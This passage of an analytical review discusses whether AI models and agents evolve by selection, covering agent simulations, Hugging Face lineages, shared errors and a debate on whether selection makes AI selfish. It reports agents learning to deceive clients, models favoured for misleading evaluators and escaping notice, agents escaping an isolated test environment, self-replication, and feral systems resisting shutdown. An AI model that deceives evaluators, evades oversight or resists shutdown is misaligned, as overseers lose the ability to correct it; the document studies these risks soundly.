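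The agents wrote constantly about collaboration, so a model reading their messages could mistake a plan for something that had happened. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same models judged every condition, but they have problems too. For example, the definition of collective memory includes storing information in artifacts, so populations that could not see artifacts were likely to score low whatever else they did.

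Some results, such as how long populations lasted and how often agents took energy from each other, come directly from the simulation's records and need no interpretation. Agents took energy far more often when artifacts were invisible, which is independent evidence that shared texts affected how agents treated one another.

The published experiments were closed to outsiders, but in July 2026 Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) invited the public to add agents to the world. The lab's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a family that wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. Another family, followed for 117 generations, set up breeding quotas and later produced a movement against them.

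These stories suggest that habits can run in families. The founder of the poetic line had a name but no personality traits, so its descendants probably picked up the habit from messages or texts. But the makers chose these stories from thousands of interactions, there was no control group, and staff had planted one of the most influential texts. Their account also gives no evidence that writing poetry helped a family get food or reproduce, so it does not show that the poets had a niche.

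### Change without selection, and reproduction without heredity

Other experiments are described in evolutionary terms but lack one of the conditions for evolution. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities and limitations, but the client, also a language model, saw only what the bidders told it. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

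When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate of the six models tested rose from 6 to 37 per cent after the rewrite. The share of an agent's turns that contained deception rose from 48 to 63 per cent. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 88 to 94 per cent, because the agents were already misleading clients in most sessions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. The term means a strategy that, once almost everyone uses it, prevents any rare alternative from spreading. The experiment did not test this. It neither removed losing agents nor copied winning ones, so the change happened within each agent rather than through selection in a population.

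It is also unclear whether honest bidders can win. Some agents received guidance to be honest when revising their instructions, and Gemini won every contract after revising this way. But by the paper's count, Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five deceptive claims per session after revising with this guidance, compared with fewer than four after revising without it. Selection might well favour deceptive bidders if the experimenters copied the winners' instructions, but honest bidders could have a niche if some clients checked bidders' claims.

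Agents can also reproduce without passing on any differences. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Their agents could share energy, kill each other for it, and use 150 units of it to reproduce. But all the agents in a population had the same system prompt, and offspring had no variable trait to inherit.

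A population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially, with few deaths, when food was plentiful and the agents could not attack. Some agents reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, while others saved more before reproducing. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of different reproductive strategies, but they did not show that offspring resembled their parents.

Differences between models were much larger. In one test, two agents had 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the two Claude models never did. When the prompt also described the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials of each kind.

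In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch treasure. Three models always set out when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross lethal poison. Three others always set out in both cases. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the refusals to a survival instinct learned from human writing, but an agent might also refuse because it expects to die before reaching the treasure. Either way, the behaviour came from training and the prompt, since the simulation had involved no selection.

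The differences between models would become heritable if one population contained several models and every offspring ran on its parent's model. Killers might then do best while rare, because most of their neighbours would be peaceful and have energy worth taking. If killers also did worse once common, killers and peaceful agents could both persist.

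## What deployed models show about variety

Researchers designed all the populations described so far. Outside the laboratory, developers copy and alter models for their own reasons, and many record what they did. The largest public record is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. It held 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026).

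Developers can produce a descendant of a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a copy further on new data. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to reduce memory use. Developers also merge models, as Abrantes and colleagues did. In distillation, a new model learns from an older model's output, so it can inherit behaviour without inheriting weights. In each case a person, or a program that a person set up, chooses the parent, much as a breeder would, though no one controls the whole population.

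### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. Publishers can tag a model with its base model and how they altered it, and Laufer and colleagues treated each tag as a link from parent to child. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members over five generations. Granite has 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized, but only two of them, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Some lineages in the snapshot are nearly 40 generations deep.

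The trees omit any relationship that nobody recorded. They also show two sizes of the same Qwen model as unrelated, because the publisher lists each as a base model. They do not include distillation links. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights.

Laufer and colleagues measured how alike related models were by comparing the labels on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and task. Members of the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did, and the similarity fell as the number of generations between relatives grew. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, which random mutation would not produce. If developers independently changed 15 per cent of the parent's labels for each child, parent and child would share 85 per cent, but two siblings would share only about 72 per cent,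 because each would have its own changes. If developers made the same changes to every child, siblings would match completely and still differ from their parent. Developers were apparently altering their models' labels in similar ways.

Several traits changed mostly in one direction. Parent and child had different licences in about 15 per cent of cases. Most of these changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones, and some may have breached the parent's terms. Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed few, usually including English. A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of descendants had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Task labels changed in 23 per cent of cases, typically from basic tasks such as feature extraction to text generation or classification.

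Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and developers' habits. That is plausible, but the trends are not yet evidence of selection. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences leave more descendants, whereas comparing parents with children measures mutation. Mutation can favour one direction without selection, which may be why accuracy rose in the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues. The labels are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since a child whose page lists only English may still understand every language its parent did.

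In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) tracked a trait that takes more work to acquire, the ability to handle images together with text. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text generators, only 50 (0.2 per cent) produced a vision-language model. Fine-tuning a vision-language model produced another in 66 per cent of cases. Three models were the parents in 49 per cent of these cases, which Cebrian compares to the founder effect in biology, where a few individuals start a new population.

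The gap between the two kinds of lineage may be smaller than it appears in the records. About 60 per cent of vision-language models have no recorded parent, but many such models reuse an existing text model as a component. A developer who attaches an image-reading network to a text model may publish the result as a new model.

### Shared mistakes

In farming, a monoculture is a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In AI, the word means a population or market in which most systems share an ancestor, parts or blind spots. A market can have many models and still be a monoculture, so researchers compare how the models behave.

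*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a test of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time, against a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a harder test, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

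Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors, but on the harder test each factor added only seven or eight percentage points, far less than the gap between 13 and 42. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

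Random guessing may be the wrong comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data of this kind with a method from psychological testing that allows each question its own difficulty. Two unconnected models that each get half of all questions right will both be right or both be wrong half of the time if every question is equally hard, but 82 per cent of the time if half of the questions are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. When Jo and colleagues also estimated how tempting each wrong answer was, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

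This correction can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the affected questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found little excess agreement among them until they added models from other companies to the analysis. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. The models make many of the same mistakes, but these tests cannot show how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

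Forecasting raises a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors can correlate even if they reach their forecasts in different ways. For example, forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

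The clearest case of monoculture is a group of copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of such copies had an average correlation of about 0.68. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4. A market made up of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent of a single copy.

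### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

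As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline makes the models look more uniform than they are, because answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Two such answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs score above 0.8, depending on how the ideas are sorted. When Jiang and colleagues used a setting meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of all pairs still scored above 0.8. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

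Sorting the answers by content avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found that 90 per cent compared time to a river. The next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5 per cent, and many others appeared a few times each. Human writers might also favour the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot study but did not use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

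Prompts can bring out some of the rarer answers. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of classifiable answers. Prompting the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés lowered this to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompt mainly changed how often the model used ideas it already produced.

### Many variants, few kinds of behaviour

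The family trees are compatible with the tests of similarity because a tree gains a member whenever someone publishes an altered copy, whether or not the copy behaves differently. A good quantized copy, for example, behaves almost exactly like its parent. Thousands of variants can therefore descend from a few ancestors and add little variety in behaviour, much as the self-copying networks of Jain and colleagues produced many genotypes but only one dominant kind of visible cell state.

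Models from the same family share recognisable habits. *LLM DNA* (2025) found relatives close together in a tree of 305 models built only from their behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by how often they gave each possible one-token answer. For 163 models with at least one known relative, the most similar model belonged to the same family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. When the researchers divided all the models into 19 groups by similarity, however, the groups barely matched the families. A model can thus have its family's small quirks while giving much the same answers as models from other families.

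Companies that train their models from scratch may still end up with similar ones, because they use much of the same text. Dalla Riva proves that a model with the lowest possible prediction error must distinguish every situation that its training text distinguishes. The simplest such model makes no other distinctions, so two unrelated models that came close to this ideal on the same text would make the same ones. Their similarity would come from convergence, as it did among the Core War champions of Kumar and colleagues, rather than from common descent. Dalla Riva tested the theory only on small laboratory models.

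### Learning from a parent's output

Models may also become more alike because they learn from each other's output. Gilestro notes that synthetic data made up more than 98 per cent of the material in some documented alignment pipelines, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. To study this over many generations, Gilestro represents a model as a list of items, such as facts or habits, each with a probability. A child model trains on *n* samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies it finds there. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift.

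Suppose a parent compares time to a river in 80 per cent of its answers, to a thief in 15 per cent and to a weaver in 5 per cent, and its child trains on 20 of these answers. The chance that none of them mentions a weaver is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the sample contains 17 rivers and three thieves, the child will use the river in 85 per cent of its answers and never use the weaver. Diversity, measured by *H*, falls from 0.335 to 0.255. The weaver is lost through chance in sampling, without any selection against it, and descendants that learn only from this child cannot recover it.

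Among real networks, Gilestro's sequence generators lost variety more slowly than this simple model predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost variety faster than predicted. It started with 30 kinds of handwritten digit, and after 15 generations of training on the previous generation's drawings, only one was left. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of each generation's training data, all 30 kinds survived.

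Adding real data works like immigration into an isolated population. If each generation trains on *m* real samples and a much larger number of samples from its parent, diversity settles at about

*H*\* × 2*m* / (2*m* + 1),

where *H*\* is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of that diversity, and ten preserve 95 per cent. The number of samples from the parent drops out of the formula. A larger number dilutes the real data, but it also slows drift to the same extent. Ten real samples therefore preserve about 95 per cent whether the child trains on 200 of its parent's samples or two million. What matters is how many real samples there are, not their share of the total.

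Ten real documents may not be enough for a language model, because *H* depends mostly on common items and can stay high while many rare ones disappear. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in any one generation, even if each generation includes 10,000 real samples. Gilestro's image generator also needed about twice the share of real data that the simple model did. Variety among the parents may offer further protection. *Data Pollination* (2026) reports, from experiments with 320 language models, that a diverse population sharing its output can resist the collapse seen when a single lineage trains on itself.

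### When merging helps and when it fails

Having several parents does not automatically protect a rare skill. Suppose only one of four parents has the skill, which appears in 1 per cent of its output. If the child trains on ten samples from the average of all four, the skill makes up 0.25 per cent of that average and has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing in the samples. If the child instead trains on ten samples from one parent chosen at random, the chance is 2.4 per cent, because the skilled parent is chosen only one time in four. The two chances are similar because averaging guarantees that the skilled parent contributes but cuts its contribution to a quarter.

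Biologists once raised the same difficulty for Darwin, because a rare advantage would soon disappear if offspring were an average of their parents. In Gilestro's model, having several parents becomes beneficial again if the child keeps each item at the highest strength found in any parent. In the example, this would raise the chance to nearly 10 per cent. But this method needs a reliable test to identify the best parent for each skill.

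Merging language models averages their weights rather than their output, so this arithmetic is only a guide. On easy tasks, merging three specialists with seven billion parameters gave a score of 0.87, better than the best specialist's 0.81. On hard tasks, the merged model scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50. Averaging lowers performance little when all the original models can nearly do the task already, and more when only one of them has a needed skill.

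Abrantes and colleagues suggested that models that merge might split into species that can no longer merge with each other. Gilestro's experiments show that this could happen when models learn conflicting answers to the same inputs. Image classifiers that had learned different classes in separate training runs still merged well, even after training apart for 6.4 times as long as their original training. But when the classifiers had learned conflicting answers, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97 to 3 per cent as the share of classes in conflict rose.

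Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught two models to sort in opposite directions when given the request "sort this list", which leaves the direction open. Each model did well by its own convention, but the merged model did worse than either. Across 39 pairs of specialists, merging tended to do more damage when the two parents disagreed more often (a moderate rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between their weights did not predict the damage.

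Conflict does not explain every failed merge. In another experiment, three lineages learned a new skill in each of six generations. Those that merged with another lineage every time ended with an average accuracy of 27 per cent, against about 80 per cent for those that never merged. When Gilestro changed the generation in which the lineages met conflicting conventions, accuracy still collapsed at nearly the same time. Something else that builds up over the generations must have contributed, possibly the amount of training or the number of skills.

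Two model lineages would stay different more easily if they could not be merged, since merging blends them. But this would not give them separate niches, because they could still compete for the same users, and one could replace the other.

### Downloads, categories and niches

A type's fitness depends on the copies it leaves in later generations, so downloads are a poor measure of a model's fitness. In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues used, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A script that fetches the same model every night adds to its downloads without producing a new variant. The number of children is a better measure, but still a poor one, because some children, like most of Granite's, leave no descendants. Success also depends on publicity, the licence and the size of the publisher,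 so even having many descendants does not show that users found a model better.

The presence of many models on Hugging Face also does not show that they can coexist in competition, since a model can remain on the site for years without a single user. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) could assign a task category to only 49.2 per cent of the models it examined, and describes the rest as largely experimental or inactive. The family trees leave out the closed models behind many of the most popular products, and companies seldom disclose which models those were derived from.

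A product category such as "coding assistant" is not automatically a niche either. If one general model served programmers better than every specialist, the category would remain but the specialists could disappear. A category may also contain several niches, perhaps one for large models in data centres and another for small ones that run on phones. To identify a niche, researchers would need to know whether a type of model gains users when it is rare and loses them as similar models multiply. Laufer and colleagues leave niche formation to future work. The withdrawal of a popular model could serve as a natural experiment, showing whether its users move to the most similar remaining model or to the best one overall.

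## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

When customers and developers decide which models leave descendants, they also decide which traits spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects the result to be bad for people. He argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, that competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over which systems spread, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish traits. If all three claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers manage to build unselfish ones.

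Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and the killer leaves more offspring. An AI system that takes over a person's job is often selfish too. This definition covers much more than the traits that worry Hendrycks most, which are deceiving people, seeking power and resisting being switched off. Evidence that AI systems spread at someone's expense is therefore not yet evidence that they will do these things.

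A hypothetical example shows how competition might favour such traits. One company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they sometimes earn more, and other companies copy them. As months pass without a visible mistake, the companies also check their agents less to save money. Agents like the rival's could therefore spread, with little oversight, even if no company wanted that result.

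### Meeting the conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because users need different things. Heredity is also likely, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. The experiments with language-model agents confirm that such populations can evolve. The records on Hugging Face show variation and inheritance among deployed models, but nobody has yet shown which traits cause a model to leave more descendants.

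The most detailed reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet the conditions but object that these conditions are too weak to predict much. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes make small differences to fitness, and individuals succeed because of their own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases, because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate.

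AI development also differs from the clearest cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and they often replace a whole design instead of adjusting it. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, people with some understanding of the systems choose which changes to make and which systems to keep.

Borrowing does not make a population safe, because a harmful trait can spread faster if developers copy it from each other. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that large, deliberate changes do make evolution harder to predict. In its model, each AI system designs its successors, while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness does not necessarily rise. For example, if every system can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls whatever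 people prefer, because they have nothing better to select.

Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of identical descendants. Under these assumptions, the population's fitness converges on the highest level it can reach. Ordinary software easily meets the second assumption because people can copy it exactly. A system that redesigns itself in every generation might not, so Hendrycks's prediction that the fittest systems will prevail is less secure for the self-improving systems that cause the most concern.

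### Whether people keep control of selection

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw.

Domesticated AI systems would not necessarily be safe. Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Under domestication, people do the selecting, so the outcome depends on what they want and can recognise, and need not resemble the outcome among wild animals.

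Hendrycks answers that competition can produce results that no selector wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had expected competition to erode its safety.

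These two examples show that a competitive industry can become safer, but not that this is usual. In both industries, accidents are easy to notice, investigators can usually find the cause, and the company responsible pays heavily. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs because it has so many uses that regulators cannot list all the ways it might fail, and because its designers do not fully understand how it works. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, customers who paid for short answers without checking them got wrong ones. Competition may therefore improve only the kinds of safety that customers can see.

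Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, raised another objection in an April 2026 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They pointed out that no single breeder controls models whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters.

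In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the article, Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Many farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without any central plan. Because the selectors want different things, Boudry expects them to pull AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

Different selectors create different niches. This is a good argument against a takeover, but it also implies that harmful types could persist alongside docile ones. If criminals keep paying for systems that evade filters, those systems have a niche no matter how many honest customers there are. Boudry accepts that people may breed AI for harmful purposes, and he blames those people rather than blind evolution. This distinction helps explain the harm but has little bearing on whether it occurs.

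None of the experiments tests whether competition weakens human control, because in each one the researchers fixed the rules of the world beforehand. To support this premise, Hendrycks would need evidence that companies relax the constraints on their AI systems when competition intensifies, and that the less constrained systems leave more descendants than equally capable rivals. Boudry and Friederich would need to show that customers, regulators and courts penalise unsafe systems strongly enough to cancel that advantage.

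### What selection favours when people do the choosing

The most serious objection to Hendrycks concerns his inference from selection to selfishness. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because both meet the same conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree that they do, but argue that he then uses examples of blind selection to predict the result of breeding. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing, so selection in the broad sense does not imply selfishness.

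Even blind selection can favour altruism. According to Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology, a costly act of help can spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* measures how much more likely than a random individual the recipient is to carry the same trait. In the Donor Game, where gifts double in value, *r* would have to exceed one half if reputation played no part. Copies of one AI system that deal mainly with each other could easily meet this condition.

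But the rule does not protect people, who are not copies of the system. Helping non-relatives usually spreads because the helper gets help in return, directly or through reputation, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from human help. Selection could still favour helping people through domestication, to which Hendrycks gives less weight. As long as people decide which systems to copy, systems that serve people will be copied more. Lo and Zhao mention a companion paper on when selection in mixed populations of humans and artificial agents produces behaviour that benefits humans, and whether that behaviour lasts.

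However, a system can please people without serving them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant. It warns that a flattering system will confirm people's false beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks similarly notes that a system may spread merely by appearing useful. Both sides expect selection to reward appearances, but they disagree about how dangerous the result would be.

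Harris's model shows how this can happen while people control all the copying. It uses the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average, *Z*, into two parts:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*f*, *z*)/*F* + *T*.

Here *z* is an individual's trait value, *f* is its fitness and *F* is the average fitness. The first term is selection, which raises the average trait value if fitter individuals have more of the trait. The second, *T*, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. Harris proves, under the assumptions above, that if misleading the evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution will select for both real ability and misleading the evaluators.

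Suppose that half of a population misleads its evaluators and the other half is honest. All are equally able, but each misleading system gets 1.2 copies for every copy of an honest one. Selection alone raises the misleading systems' share from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in one generation. If developers then retrain more than one in twelve of the misleading copies to be honest, the share falls instead. To eliminate the misleading type, they would have to correct more than one in six in each generation, because its advantage over the average is greatest when it is rare.

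Boudry argues that deception currently lowers an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. In the example, this means that retraining corrects enough of the misleading copies. That may be true of deception that evaluators notice, but they can't correct deception they miss, and selection here favours the ability to escape notice. A company could test the claim by planting known deceptive models among honest ones and measuring how many of the deceptive ones pass its evaluations.

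Boudry and Friederich consider a related case, in which a selfish AI system understands how people select it and hides its motives. They answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They also say that a Darwinian account would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Harris's model requires only that some systems' answers mislead evaluators more than others' and that this difference is heritable. The charge of circularity does not apply to it, because no system needs a motive.

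Experiments support a link between blind selection and selfish behaviour, but the link does not always hold. Parasites evolved in Tierra, but mutualism helped types persist in the simulations of Pachepsky and colleagues, and generosity spread in some of Vallinder and Hughes's populations. The outcome in these experiments depended on how individuals could affect one another and, in the language-model populations, on which model was used.

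Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) reject the emphasis on selfishness altogether in *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite. The collapse of accuracy in the simulated market is one reason to take that view seriously, because it harmed customers without any agent intending it. The terse agents were still selfish by Hendrycks's broad definition, so the disagreement is partly about words. It still matters in practice, because someone who looks only for ambitious or self-interested systems would miss this kind of harm.

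### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues use the term evolvable AI for systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder setting, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, where selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception mainly in the ecosystem setting, so on this point they are closer to Boudry and Friederich than to Hendrycks.

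The research team disagrees with Boudry and Friederich about how safe breeding is. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the animal or plant escape. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which is largely why people can control other species. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the team also warns that an organism need not be intelligent to manipulate another. The rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the mammals it infects.

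Boudry answers that ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and although no human can now beat these programs, they are no harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that every kind of cognitive ability threatens control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes software and persuades people has abilities that would help it evade control if anything in its training or instructions led it to try.

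Müller and colleagues mainly describe what such systems could do, and Boudry what they would be inclined to do. Danger requires both the ability and the inclination to do harm, so neither argument settles the matter. Ignoring controllability is dangerous if it is correlated with ability, which none of the experiments with language-model agents tested. Müller and colleagues would need to show that more capable variants are also harder to correct, and that selection for capability makes correction harder over several generations. Boudry would need to show that developers can raise ability while keeping controllability constant in agents with a wide range of actions.

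The two sides also classify current systems differently. Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, as a step towards the ecosystem setting. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry seems right about the system as Zhang and colleagues ran it, since its agents competed to be copied under rules that the researchers wrote. Other systems may be harder to classify, which is why Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable limits in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

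### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these objections into a letter to PNAS titled "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues published a reply on 2 July 2026, and Boudry responded to it in *What Does AI Want?*.

The reply begins with the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could destroy human society. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks reached similar views from different backgrounds.

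Boudry objects that precaution can cause harm when it ignores the benefits of a technology. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution kills people. Some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots. Boudry accepts that a special rule might make sense for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but doubts that expertise in AI is enough to predict what goals a future system would have.

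The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Müller and colleagues draw. Preparing for the worst outcome at any cost would require a separate argument. In practice the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

Müller and colleagues next argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI by its phenotype. People can observe what a system does in tests, but they do not understand its workings well enough to rule out rare failures. Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But Boudry and Friederich had themselves noted that domesticated potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

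The comparison with older breeding shows that selection by phenotype can work, but a defect in a popular AI model can appear everywhere that people use it, whereas a bad potato harms the people who eat it. Suppose an AI system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then use the system a million times a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day.

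The dispute over deception is about what the word means. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems could gain power over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including self-replication with heritable variation. Boudry replies that language models only imitate the deception in human writing. A moth whose markings fool a predator leaves more offspring, so its genes benefit from the deception. Boudry says that deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies, so the model has no comparable interest in deceiving them.

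Harris's model shows that if developers use people's approval to decide which AI models to copy or build on, a model's descendants do depend on the impression it makes. This reply leaves that out. Nobody in the exchange presents data from successive generations of models to show whether such selection has already increased deception. A person who acts on a false answer is also worse off whether or not the system had an interest in deceiving them.

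Boudry also distinguishes the narrow, temporary goals that people give to software from the lasting drives of animals, and says that a language model without a request would sit idle forever. Readers of his essay replied by citing the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment. That case shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways their operators did not intend, but nobody has traced the behaviour to differences in how many copies earlier agents left, so it isn't evidence that evolution gave them the goal.

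In discussing how near the threat is, Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, though they accept that evolution did not produce this ability. Boudry stresses that people have controlled AI throughout its history. For evolution to start outside human control, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways, and each would have to leave more than one surviving successor on average before people removed it. Evidence of both would strengthen the claim that the threat is near much more than another example of a system copying itself once.

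The last disagreement concerns the April article's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that wild selection had shaped the ancestors of the Covid virus for hundreds of millions of years. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people had known the possible routes to such a disease and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes. His original point remains useful, because evolution in the wild might need many generations to produce a drive for self-preservation. But an escaped AI system would not have to evolve its skills, because it would already have them from training.

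### If AI reproduced without supervision

Both sides agree that AI reproducing and competing without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They would expect many generations of such competition to produce systems that protect themselves and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead, which would end blind selection without making people safe.

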